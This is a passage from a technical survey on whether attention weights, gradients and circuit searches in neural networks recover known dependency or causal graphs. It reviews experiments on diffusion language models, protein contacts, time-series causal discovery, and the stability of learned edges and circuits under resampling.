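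$$0.2+0.8\times(0.2+0.8\times0.5)=0.68$$

The networks' averages are well below this, so their maps apparently did not reliably pick out even the target's own links. A target with many true links lowers FiGNN's score further, however good the rest of its map is, because FiGNN learns no links to the target and the researchers filled in zeros for them.

A model that has to predict every variable gives a very different result. *DAPD* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a text of hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, in any order. These models are trained to restore randomly hidden tokens, so every position is sometimes the target.

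Their test used sequences of nine tokens. The first five, $X_1$ to $X_5$, are random digits from 0 to 2. The other four follow from them:

$$Y_i=(X_i+X_{i+1})\bmod 3$$

Each rule links three tokens to one another, which makes 12 true links among 36 pairs. These links are hard to detect because any two tokens, considered alone, are independent. Knowing that $X_1$ is 2 does not help predict $Y_1$ unless $X_2$ is also known. A table of pairwise correlations would therefore show none of the links.

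Kim and colleagues trained 30 eight-layer models. They scored each pair of tokens by averaging the attention weights in both directions, over all heads in the last two layers. The AUROC, averaged over the steps of the filling-in process, was 0.928, and true links had on average 2.2 times the weight of false ones. Adding up a token's scores also gave a good estimate of how many links it has relative to other tokens, with only 4% of token pairs ranked in the wrong order. Choosing a cut-off that recovers exactly the right links remained difficult.

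The scores cover only pairs of tokens that are both still hidden. At the first step all nine tokens are hidden, so attending to another position cannot reveal its value, yet the AUROC was already 0.923. The weights must therefore reflect which positions the model has learned to attend to, even when the tokens there are hidden. They are good evidence of a dependency in the training data, but they do not show that the model used one token's value to predict another.

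Kim and colleagues use the scores to speed up text generation. If a model fills in both gaps in "The capital of … is …" at once, it may combine "France" with "London", since each word is plausible alone. Their method avoids filling in strongly linked positions in the same step. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it averaged 45 steps and solved 36.6% of the problems, compared with 256 steps and 39.0% when filling in one token at a time. Nobody knows the true graph for such texts, so the speed-up is only indirect evidence that the links are right.

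### Averages over layers and heads

Averaging could also explain the failure on tables. If one head tracks the true links and many others do not, averaging may hide its signal. Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that averaging might obscure some signals but see no strong evidence that another method would change their conclusion.

The toy language task supports them in part, because averaging cost accuracy there without destroying the signal:

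| Layers included in the average | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last two | 0.93 |
| Last four | 0.90 |
| All eight | 0.87 |
| First four | 0.81 |
| First only | 0.73 |

Even the average over all layers and heads scored 0.87, so averaging does not necessarily reduce a good map to chance. The two experiments also differ in their data. The toy task has noise-free rules, with one rule covering the whole data set, whereas the variables in the tables are noisy and one can often substitute for another.

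Kim and colleagues used the 12 true links in the known graph to find that the last two layers worked best. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true links, and the best and worst choices of layers differ by 0.20. For large language models, the researchers applied the same principle and averaged the last 30% of layers.

The same problem is easier to see in research on grammar. Here the known graph consists of dependency links that linguists annotate in sentences, for instance from a verb to its object. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues examined each of BERT's 144 attention heads. For each word, they checked whether the word it attended to most was its grammatical partner. One head found the verb for about 87% of direct objects, compared with 40% for the best fixed-distance rule, such as always picking the word two back. But no single head did well across all relations. The best got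 about 35% right, compared with 26% for a rule that always picks the next word.

Phu Mon Htut and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They found heads that track particular relations better than simple rules do, but when they built a complete tree for each sentence from one head's weights, the trees were not much better than trivial ones. Finding the heads that track relations requires grammatical annotations, because a weight table doesn't label which head tracks direct objects, for example. These results show that some heads contain grammatical information, but they don't justify inferring grammar from a head that an analyst picked because its map looked convincing.

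A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, so positions far apart in the chain can touch. Laboratory measurements of the folded shape show which positions are in contact, providing a physical standard for checking learned edges. Roshan Rao and colleagues showed in 2020 that the attention maps of transformers trained only to restore hidden amino acids contain these contacts. They fitted a logistic regression with a coefficient for each attention head on as few as 20 proteins with known structures, then applied it to thousands of others. Their largest model predicted contacts better than a leading method that compares related sequences.

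The transformer was trained without protein structures, but the regression was fitted to them, so the result is only partly unsupervised. It is still convincing because the regression used only 20 labelled proteins. A regression can hardly learn the physics of folding from so few examples, so it must mostly be selecting heads that already track contacts. AT2 works on the same principle, learning a coefficient for each head from ablations.

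Later work removed the need for labels by using the model's predictions instead of its attention weights. In 2024, Zhidian Zhang and colleagues changed one amino acid at a time in the input of a protein language model and recorded how its predictions at all other positions changed. They could also identify contacts from the resulting table of sensitivities. The table reflects the whole calculation from input to output, so nobody has to choose an attention head.

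### Structure supplied by the designer

A learned map can also match a known graph because the designer put the graph into the model. Batu El and colleagues examined this in 2025 with graph transformers, which apply attention to the nodes of a given graph. They combined the attention weights across heads and layers and compared the strongest links with the input graph. F1 was below 4% when the network could attend to any node without a structural bias, and ranged from 28% to 86% when it had a bias towards the graph's own edges.

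The network received the edges as an input, so the higher figures are not evidence of discovery. The low figures do not prove failure, because the input graph might be a poor guide to the labels that the network has to predict, and a network should ignore edges that don't help it predict them.

Giving a model the correct structure can still improve its predictions. Dubbeldam and colleagues repeated their experiment with a mask that allowed only the true links. On the first nonlinear data set with 1,000 rows, the mask raised the share of variance explained from 0.62 to 0.69 for INCE, from 0.61 to 0.70 for T2G-Former, and from 0.69 to 0.70 for FT-Transformer. With 4,000 rows, INCE's gain shrank to 0.02 and FT-Transformer's almost vanished, presumably because the networks had enough data to predict well without the mask.

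FiGNN did not benefit from the true graph. Dubbeldam and colleagues suggest that this is because it pools the vectors of all variables before making its prediction, whereas the other models read the prediction from a node for the target. When they changed T2G-Former to pool its vectors too, it benefited less from the true graph. A network that pools its vectors can combine any inputs at the last step, so its edges constrain it less.

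Studies of collective motion use a milder form of built-in structure. In 2019, Francisco Heras and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a zebrafish in a group would turn left or right. One module calculates how each neighbour would influence the turn, another gives each neighbour a weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted average. The design does not specify which fish interact, but the weights have a clear meaning because no later layers mix the neighbours and the value that each weight multiplies can be inspected.

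When the researchers simulated fish that followed a known rule, the network recovered both the rule and the number of neighbours. Judging by the weights, each fish in real groups of 60 to 100 typically responds to 8 to 22 others, and more strongly to those that are close or on a collision course. There is no known graph for the real fish to check this against. Two neighbours may also turn together because both have seen the same thing, and the network would then give weight to a neighbour that had no influence.

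### The gradient-energy theorem

The experiments so far don't explain why a model trained only to predict would recover true links. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, offer a proof for time series. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who traced the indirect-object circuit.) They consider variables recorded at regular intervals, where each new value depends on some of the past values, on unrecorded influences and on random noise. The aim is to find each variable's parents, the past values that affect it directly.

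Let *Y* be the next value of one variable, and let *X* contain all recorded values in a window of past time steps. The score gradient energy of one past value $X_j$ is

$$H_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(Y\mid X)\right)^2\right]$$

Here *p*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability density of the next value given the past. The derivative measures how much this density responds to a small change in $X_j$, and squaring prevents positive and negative responses from cancelling out. The theorem states that $X_j$ is a parent of *Y* if and only if $H_j$ is greater than zero. It needs four main assumptions:

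1. Unrecorded influences on *Y* carry no information about the non-parents once the parents are known.
2. Every cause acts with a delay of at least one time step.
3. The window is long enough to include all parents.
4. The data are faithful to the graph, which means that two variables are never independent by coincidence when the graph links them.

"Faithful" here describes data, not an explanation. Data are unfaithful, for example, when a cause only flips the sign of symmetric noise. The cause affects every outcome, but *Y* has the same distribution whichever way the cause is set, so no amount of data could reveal it.

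There are also technical conditions, one of which requires that the past values can vary separately. This rules out exact copies and avoids the problem with the third model in the discussion of DAG-faithfulness, where *B* was exactly proportional to *A*, so the data could not determine which of them mattered.

Suppose first that $X_j$ is not a parent. By the first assumption, it adds no information about *Y* once the parents are known, so the density of *Y* does not change with $X_j$. The derivative is then zero everywhere, so $H_j$ is zero. Now suppose that $H_j$ is zero. Then the density does not depend on $X_j$, so *Y* and $X_j$ are independent given all the other past values. Faithfulness rules out this independence when $X_j$ is a parent, so $X_j$ is not a parent.

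If the trained model has learned the true density, its gradients show which past values carry extra information about *Y*. This follows from calculus for any data that meet the technical conditions. Inferring that those values cause *Y* depends entirely on the assumptions about hidden influences, delays and cancellation, none of which a perfect forecast can establish.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a constant variance σ², so that *Y* = *f*(*X*) + noise. The derivative of the log-density is then the noise times ∂*f*/∂$x_j$, divided by σ², and the formula simplifies to

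$$H_j=\frac{G_j}{\sigma^2},\qquad G_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

If *Y* is $2X_1$ plus noise with variance 4, then $G_1$ is 4 and $H_1$ is 1, and both are zero for any other input. Learning the average forecast *f* is enough in this case, and ordinary training on squared errors does that.

The average is not enough, however, when an input changes only how widely *Y* varies. Bad news, for example, might make a share price more volatile without changing its average. The average forecast does not respond to such an input, so *G* is zero, although *H* is positive. Wang and colleagues train with squared errors for simplicity, so their method would miss such a link even though the general theorem covers it.

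### From gradients to a graph

The theorem applies to any model that fits the density well, and nothing in it is specific to transformers. Wang and colleagues chose a transformer because it can handle many variables and long windows. They extract a graph in three steps:

1. Rescale every variable to the same mean and variance, turn each past value into a token, and train the transformer to predict the next value of every variable.
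2. For each prediction, use layer-wise relevance propagation to score every past value. In their version, the score is the input multiplied by a gradient with modified rules for attention, normalisation and nonlinear steps. Then average the absolute scores over many predictions.
3. For each variable, keep the *k* past values with the highest scores as its parents.

The second step departs from the theorem, which covers only squared gradients. Wang and colleagues use the relevance score as a proxy for *G*, expecting the two to rise and fall together. This is reasonable for linear relations but can fail for others. If *Y* changes steeply only when an input is near zero, the gradient is large only where the input is small, so their product understates the link.

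The third step is necessary because a model trained on limited data never has a gradient of exactly zero. A ranking with a cut-off therefore replaces the theorem's test of whether *H* is greater than zero. Wang and colleagues used *k* = 3, which is also the average number of parents in their simulations. They also tried a threshold based on equal shares for all candidates, but it became less precise as the window grew.

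To check the relevance scores, the researchers raised each input by one standard deviation and measured how the forecasts changed. The changes correlated strongly with the scores. This is evidence that the scores describe the trained model, but it does not show that changing the real-world variables would have the same effects.

The simulated series had between 10 and 100 variables and from 50,000 to a million time steps. The table gives the F1 scores of the transformer and three established methods. DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM fit linear models, and PCMCI tests for conditional independence. In the last column, a small neural network combines the parents with the noise, which makes the noise non-additive.

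| Method | Linear, 10 variables | Linear, 100 variables | Nonlinear, 100 variables | Noise not additive, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| PCMCI | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

On linear data, the transformer did about as well as the best established methods. Its large lead on nonlinear data with 100 variables is partly due to the methods it was compared with. Two of them assume linear relations, and the tested version of PCMCI uses partial correlations, which measure linear dependence. The transformer also beat two nonlinear methods on the same data, which scored 0.18 and 0.02. Its cut-off matched the true average number of links, whereas the other methods had to determine how many links to report. Wang and colleagues found that setting *k* far from its true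 value could change the result considerably on linear data.

The transformer also tended to give the most recent time step too much credit, even when the true parents were further back. (Series whose graph changes over time are the subject of a later section.)

### Attention weights in shallow and deep models

Wang and colleagues also built graphs directly from the attention weights of their forecasters. The graphs from one-layer models were much more accurate than those from four-layer models and agreed better with the relevance scores. In the four-layer models, the attention weights showed little of the structure that the gradients recovered.

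The difference is consistent with how deeper transformers mix positions. After the first layer, an attention weight no longer refers to a single past value. A past value can then affect the forecast through several routes, none of which needs a large weight on the value's original position.

On nonlinear relations and long delays, the deeper models' gradients recovered the graph more accurately, but their attention weights became a less useful guide to it. Restricting a model to one layer keeps the weights readable but may prevent it from learning these relations.

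The toy language models seem to contradict this, since they had eight layers and attention in the last two worked best. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The toy task has only nine tokens and one rule, and its scores come from positions that are still hidden and so have no value of their own to mix. Still, the contrast shows that the number of layers alone does not determine whether attention matches a known graph. Training a model to predict every variable does not guarantee a match either, since Wang and colleagues' four-layer forecasters were also trained that way.

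### Do the gradients need a transformer?

Wang and colleagues replaced the transformer with a small convolutional network, which has no attention. In many of the simulated settings, its gradients recovered the graph about as well as the deep transformer's.

They also tested the method on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic time series for air quality, road traffic and medicine, each with a reference graph. Because they were worried about the amount of data, they simplified the transformer to one layer with one head, fed in all variables at each time step as a single vector, and added a penalty that pushes weak gradients towards zero. The table compares the transformer's AUROC with the scores of a plain two-layer feed-forward network, read in the same way, and two other methods.

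| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| JRNGC-F | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The feed-forward network beat the transformer on two of the three data sets. JRNGC-F, a neural version of Granger causality that also uses the model's gradients, had the highest AUROC in the comparison on air quality and traffic. These results support reading links from gradients, but not the implication in the paper's title that transformers are inherently better at it. The researchers argue for transformers mainly because they expect these models to improve with more data.

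Large-scale pretraining has not yet solved the problem of recovering known graphs. Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many different series, gave good but imperfect forecasts on three new linear data sets, and the graphs from its gradients were worse than those from a model trained on the data. Further training on the new series improved both the forecasts and the graphs, as did labeling the variables, even with random labels. Without labels, the model apparently had trouble telling the variables apart.

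### Hidden common causes

The theorem's first assumption is the hardest to defend in practice. In the earlier traffic example, the same commuters fill the junction first and the outlying roads later. If nobody records when they leave home, the speed at the junction helps predict later speeds on the outlying roads. A well-trained model will then have a large gradient for the junction, and the method will report a link that does not exist on the road.

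This error arises when the same hidden process affects both the past values and the new one. A hidden influence that leaves no trace in earlier readings, such as a gust of wind that slows traffic once, only adds noise. Effects that are faster than the recording interval have a similar result to the shared hidden process, because the model does not receive the current values of the other variables.

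Wang and colleagues simulated series with 0, 3, 5 and 10 hidden variables. Precision is the share of reported links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that the method reports.

| Hidden variables | Precision | Recall | F1, transformer | F1, DYNOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

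They conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links when variables are hidden. The theory predicts this, but the cut-off could explain the whole decline. The method picks three parents for each of the ten recorded variables, so it always reports 30 links. The precision figures imply that about 27 true links existed when nothing was hidden, but only about 13 with ten hidden variables, because links from hidden variables no longer count. If only 13 links exist, at least 17 of the 30 reported must be wrong, even if the method ranks them perfectly. DYNOTEARS can report fewer links, and its score hardly changed. An AUROC for the transformer's scores would have separated the two explanations.

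As a remedy, Wang and colleagues pass the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a method designed to handle hidden causes. L-PCMCI examines only the links in that graph, which makes the search much faster, and the combination was considerably more accurate than the transformer alone. But L-PCMCI cannot restore a link that the transformer missed. This did no harm in the simulations with hidden variables, where recall stayed at 1.00, but on the nonlinear data with 100 variables the transformer had missed 40% of the true links.

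## Stability under noise, resampling and retraining

Most learned edges have no known graph to check them against. Researchers can still repeat the analysis after adding noise, resampling the data or retraining the model, and see whether the same edges appear. The conclusion they can draw from a match depends on which change they made.

| What changes | What stays the same | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
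| The input, slightly | Trained model and method | Change in the explanation per unit of change in the input |
| The examples behind the explanation | Trained model and method | Rank correlation between average scores, or overlap between sets of edges |
| The training run | Architecture and method | Difference between two runs' weights on the same input |
| The analysis settings, such as a threshold | Trained model and examples | Overlap between sets of edges |

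Unlike the other changes, retraining produces a new model, whose explanation may rightly differ, as with the 40 bracket-matching networks. But an edge that depends on the random starting point is weak evidence for a claim about the data, because the data were the same each time.

### Three measures

For small changes of input, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a local Lipschitz ratio in 2018:

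$$L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

*E(x)* is the explanation for input *x*, such as a row of attention weights, and *r* is the largest change to the input the analyst allows. If moving a word's vector by 0.01 changes the weights by 0.05, the ratio is at least 5.

A low ratio is not always desirable. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and $x_2$ otherwise. When $x_3$ moves from 0.001 to −0.001, a faithful explanation has to shift credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, even if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal and the output stays the same.

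For two lists of scores, the usual measure is a rank correlation. For two sets of edges, it is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either set:

$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

The Jaccard index *J*, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both graphs, falls quickly as the graphs diverge. Two graphs with 30 edges each that share 20 have a *J* of 20/40, or 0.5, although each contains two thirds of the other's edges. A difference in size also limits *J*. Graphs with 10 and 40 edges cannot score above 0.25, even if the larger one contains every edge of the smaller one.

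### Stability selection

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann turned repetition into a rule for choosing edges in 2010. Their method, stability selection, has three steps:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Fit the model to that half and record which edges it selects.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the edges that appear in more than a share *t* of the runs.

Let *p* be the number of candidate edges and *q* the average number selected per run. If *t* is above one half, the expected number of false edges among those kept, E[*V*], has an upper bound:

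$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}$$

Thirty-two variables give about 1,000 ordered pairs, each a candidate edge. With 1,000 candidates, 20 edges per run and *t* = 0.9, the bound is 400/800, or 0.5.

If the method selects a false edge no more often than an average candidate, the probability of selecting it in one run is at most 20/1,000, or 0.02. The probability of selecting it in both of two halves of the data that share no rows is then at most 0.02², or 0.0004. An edge that appears in 90% of runs is missing from 10%, so at most 20% of such pairs can contain a miss, and the method selects the edge in both halves of at least 80% of pairs. For a false edge, the expected share of pairs in which this happens is at most 0.0004, so by Markov's inequality the share reaches 0.8 with a probability of at most 0.0004/0.8, or 0.0005. Over 1,000 candidates, the expected number of false edges that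 appear in at least 90% of runs is therefore at most 0.5.

The result mainly assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that it gives every false edge the same chance of selection. It also assumes that the rows are independent. Neighbouring time steps in a traffic series are not independent, so two random halves of the series contain much of the same information.

In practice, false edges are rarely equally likely to be selected. Suppose *A* drives *B* and *B* drives *C*. If *B* is measured with noise, *A* still helps predict *C*. With enough data, stability selection will then select an edge from *A* to *C* in nearly every half of the data, although *A* affects *C* only through *B*. The method removes false edges that arise by chance in sampling, but not those whose cause is present in every half.

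The bound also grows with the square of *q*, so selecting 50 edges per run instead of 20 raises it from 0.5 to about 3.1. For a neural network, each run requires retraining, so 100 runs can take a lot of compute. Calculating attributions for one trained model on 100 random halves of a test set takes much less, but because the model stays fixed, this doesn't test whether another training run would find the same edges.

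### Training attention to be stable

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, tried to make attention itself more stable. Their method replaces a text classifier's attention weights *w* with new weights $\tilde w$ that have to meet three conditions:

1. The new weights lead to nearly the same prediction as the old ones.
2. The *k* largest weights fall mostly on the same words as before.
3. Any small change δ to the new weights has little effect on the prediction.

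Training combines the three in one objective:

$$D(y_{\tilde w},y_w)+\lambda_1\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R}D(y_{\tilde w},y_{\tilde w+\delta})+\lambda_2\,L_k(w,\tilde w)$$

Here *y* is the prediction under the given weights, *D* measures the difference between two predictions, and $L_k$ penalises differences in the top *k* weights. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of each part. At each step, the method searches for the δ within radius *R* that changes the prediction most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change.

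The researchers tested the result by adding a little noise to one word's vector and by swapping a word for its closest synonym. The table shows their results for BERT on sentences from film reviews. Attention change is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at most 0.69. The prediction changes were measured with a distance that normally cannot exceed 1, so their scale is unclear and only comparisons between rows are informative.

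| Training | Attention change, noise | Prediction change, noise | Attention change, synonym | Prediction change, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 2.605 | 0.315 | 3.655 |
| With perturbed word vectors | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.175 | 0.065 |
| SEAT | 0.0000003 | 0.036 | 0.000002 | 0.028 |

SEAT's F1 score was 0.907, compared with 0.912 for ordinary training, so it gained stability with almost no loss in predictive performance. Training with perturbed word vectors made predictions much more stable under noise but attention far less stable, so stable predictions do not show that explanations are stable.

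SEAT's third condition requires the prediction to stay the same when the attention weights change, which is close to what Jain and Wallace presented as evidence against attention as explanation. Hu and colleagues' ideal is a prediction that does not change for a δ of any size, but such a prediction would not depend on the weights at all, so a heat map of them would not explain it. In practice the condition is milder, because it only covers δ up to a finite size *R*.

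Deletion tests give better evidence about faithfulness. On the same film reviews, removing the words with the largest weights had an average effect of 0.497 with SEAT and 0.003 with ordinary attention. Keeping only those words had an effect of 0.000 with SEAT and 0.310 with ordinary attention. These results support SEAT's weights as an explanation of the modified network, but the original network's weights are no more faithful than before.

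The SEAT paper tested new random seeds only on simple recurrent networks, comparing the attention weights between runs. The weights varied less with SEAT on three of the four data sets. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already found, using eight seeds, that such variation depends heavily on the task.

### Causal graphs from software data

The same problem affects graphs that algorithms infer directly from data rather than from attention weights. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) applied four established algorithms to 23 data sets about software. Most of the data sets list 20 measures of each class in a Java program, such as its number of lines of code, along with its number of bugs.

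PC deletes the link between two variables if they are independent when other variables are held fixed. FCI extends PC to allow hidden causes. GES searches for the graph with the best statistical score, and LiNGAM assumes linear relations with noise that is not normally distributed. The table gives the average Jaccard index between graphs for the bug data.

| What changed | PC | FCI | GES | LiNGAM |
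|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% of rows left out | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| The next release of the program | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| The significance threshold | 0.51 | 0.27 | n/a | n/a |
| A different program | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Leaving out 10% of the rows changes the data very little, since two such samples share about 90% of their rows. Yet if two LiNGAM graphs have the same number of edges, an index of 0.52 means that about a third of each graph's edges are missing from the other. Small samples may partly explain this, because most of the programs have only a few hundred classes. But simulated data on software projects, with 10,000 rows per set, gave even lower values, from 0.29 for LiNGAM to 0.64 for PC.

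The figures for releases are less certain, because Hulse and colleagues' discussion puts PC's overlap below 0.5 in nearly all cases, which does not fit the 0.67 in their summary. A new release may also change how the variables affect one another, so some of the changes in edges may reflect real differences between releases.

The researchers compared the graphs at 999 thresholds, from 0.001 to 0.999, with the graph at 0.001, so the experiment covers large changes as well as small ones. A high threshold keeps many more edges, which lowers the index even if all the original edges survive. However, many of the steepest falls in the index occurred between 0.025 and 0.075, a range that includes the conventional 0.05.

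Some edges still joined the same two variables but changed direction, and the index treats a reversed arrow as a different edge. In version 1.7 of the program Ant, the PC graph has lines of code causing bugs. In version 1.5, bugs affect the number of methods that a class can call, which affects lines of code. Hulse and colleagues concluded that they should not trust these data. The three-variable chain suggests a more general reason for caution, which is that observations alone often cannot determine an arrow's direction.

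### Circuits from resampled data

Circuit searches in language models have the same weakness. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as a statistical estimate and measured how much it varies. They first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by cutting it, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean. For EAP, which estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

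A circuit search averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges, so small errors in the averages can change which edges it keeps. Suppose an edge's score has a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean. After averaging over 100 prompts, the standard error is 10% of the mean. Two edges whose true averages differ by 5% will then often swap ranks, and if the cut-off falls between them, the circuit changes.

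The researchers reran the EAP-IG search on 100 bootstrap samples for each model and task. Each sample drew prompts at random from the original set, with repeats, until it reached the original size. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 across GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. It rose to 0.79 when the researchers instead generated new prompts from the same templates. One likely reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so it behaves like a smaller data set.

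Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task for which they list bootstrap results meets this standard.

Analysis settings mattered even more. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama, two choices of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Yet their circuit errors, the share of prompts for which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's, were 0.19 and 0.20.

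When different circuits have the same error, they may explain the model equally well, or their edges may do very little. On indirect object identification, five circuits with between 3 and 12 edges all had an error of 0.69. A circuit with no edges might have the same error, so researchers should report the error of an empty circuit for comparison.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits for the task with years. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 in at least 30% of them. Their ranking lists four edges that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, although a figure caption gives seven. These edges are the safest candidates for further tests. The bound from stability selection does not apply to them, because it requires fits to random halves of the data and these runs vary the settings instead.

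### Many perfect circuits in one network

More data would reduce the variation between samples, but it cannot help if a network contains several equally good circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive-or. The researchers removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and tested whether what was left still gave the right answers.

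They found 85 circuits with no errors and, on average, 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that have no effect, so they are not necessarily 85 unrelated mechanisms. The test also checks only whether a circuit is sufficient. A completeness test would reject any circuit that leaves a second working route in the rest of the network. The researchers concede that their networks are very different from large language models and that the problem may not occur in them, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale has to show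 why.

### A stable attention map in a speech detector

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) measured the stability and the faithfulness of the same attention map. The map comes from a detector that distinguishes genuine speech from two kinds of attack on voice identification. A replay attack plays back a recording of the real speaker, and a synthetic attack uses a computer-generated voice.

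The detector uses 13 layers of WavLM-Large, a network pretrained on speech. It also receives 152 conventional acoustic measurements, such as the irregularity of the vocal cords' vibration and the energy in different frequency bands. The measurements form six groups, and each group supplies a query that attends to the 13 layers. The attention weights therefore form a table of six rows and 13 columns. The final classifier receives both the attention output and the plain average of the 13 layers, so information can also bypass attention.

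To test stability, Won drew 200 bootstrap samples of the recordings and computed the average attention map for each. The rank correlation between these maps averaged 0.993, and the largest weight was in the same cell every time. Two maps from separate halves of the recordings had a correlation of 0.999.

These figures are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because an average over thousands of recordings has a small sampling error whatever the weights are. Even an untrained network might pass this test. The bootstrap also used only one detector, trained with one random seed, so it cannot show whether another training run would produce the same map.

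To test faithfulness, Won set one layer at a time to zero in the attention step, left the plain average intact, and measured the rise in the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses attacks and rejects genuine speech at the same rate. If the map is faithful, removing the layers with the largest weights should raise this rate the most.

| Attack | Rank correlation between weight and damage | *p*-value | Error rate, full detector | Error rate without the attention output |
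|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | +0.62 | 0.03 | 2.00% | 2.76% |
| Synthetic speech | −0.28 | 0.35 | 2.19% | 1.52% |

Won concludes that the map can serve as an explanation for replay attacks but not for synthetic speech. The last column fits this conclusion, since removing the whole attention output made the detector worse at recognising replays and better at recognising synthetic speech. The improvement was largest for the two synthetic attacks that the full detector recognised least well.

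Each correlation uses only 13 layers. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.1 to 0.9 for replays and about −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. These intervals may be too narrow, because neighbouring layers contain similar information and so are not independent cases. The *p*-value of 0.03 would also exceed the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for two tests. The replay result is therefore suggestive, and the synthetic speech result is compatible with a weak positive relationship.

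Won warns that removing a single layer may not reveal a real effect for synthetic speech, because neighbouring layers can supply much of the same information. He recommends removing blocks of neighbouring layers instead.

A rise in the error rate also measures whether a layer is useful, not whether the detector uses it. If the detector relies heavily on a layer that makes it less accurate, removing that layer lowers the error rate. The layer's large weight then counts as evidence against the map, even though the weight correctly reflects the detector's reliance. This could easily happen with synthetic speech, where the attention output as a whole made detection worse. Measuring how far each recording's score moves, in either direction, would test faithfulness better.

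### Stable or unstable, faithful or unfaithful

The circuits of Méloux and colleagues cover every combination of stability and faithfulness, although their paper does not group the results this way. A high Jaccard index indicates stability and a low circuit error indicates faithfulness.

| Model and task | Prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | Bootstrap samples | 1.00 | 0.08 |
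| Llama 3.2, verb agreement | Newly generated | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, later year | Bootstrap samples | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, indirect object | Bootstrap samples | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-2 small's circuit for verb agreement is stable and faithful. The search returned the same edges for all 100 samples, and the circuit nearly always gave the same answer as the full model. This happens when a few edges account for most of the model's performance on a task and score well above the cut-off, so sampling noise cannot change which edges are selected.

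Llama's circuits for the same task are fairly stable but unfaithful, since they gave a different answer from the model on 77% of prompts. Their small size is a likely cause. In the instruction-tuned version, the circuits for this task had only 16 to 25 edges, and a search can find the same strong edges every time while leaving out most of the computation. A systematic error in the method also produces stable but unfaithful explanations. For example, attention rollout will overrate an attention sink in every sample and every training run.

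An explanation can also be unstable but faithful. The exclusive-or network is the clearest case, because a search could return any of its 85 circuits and each would reproduce the network's answers. Backup heads can have a similar effect in a language model if the search keeps one of several interchangeable heads. Llama's circuits for the later year may be another example, although their moderate error could also be close to that of an empty circuit. In such cases, reporting how often each edge appears is more informative than publishing a single circuit.

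Llama's circuits for indirect objects are neither stable nor faithful, probably because the scores are noisy and the circuits are very small. In a circuit of six edges, replacing just one lowers the Jaccard index to 0.71. Using more prompts and measuring the effects by actually cutting the edges would reduce the noise. If the circuits then became stable but kept their high error, the remaining problem would be their size or the selection method.

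## Stability when the regime changes

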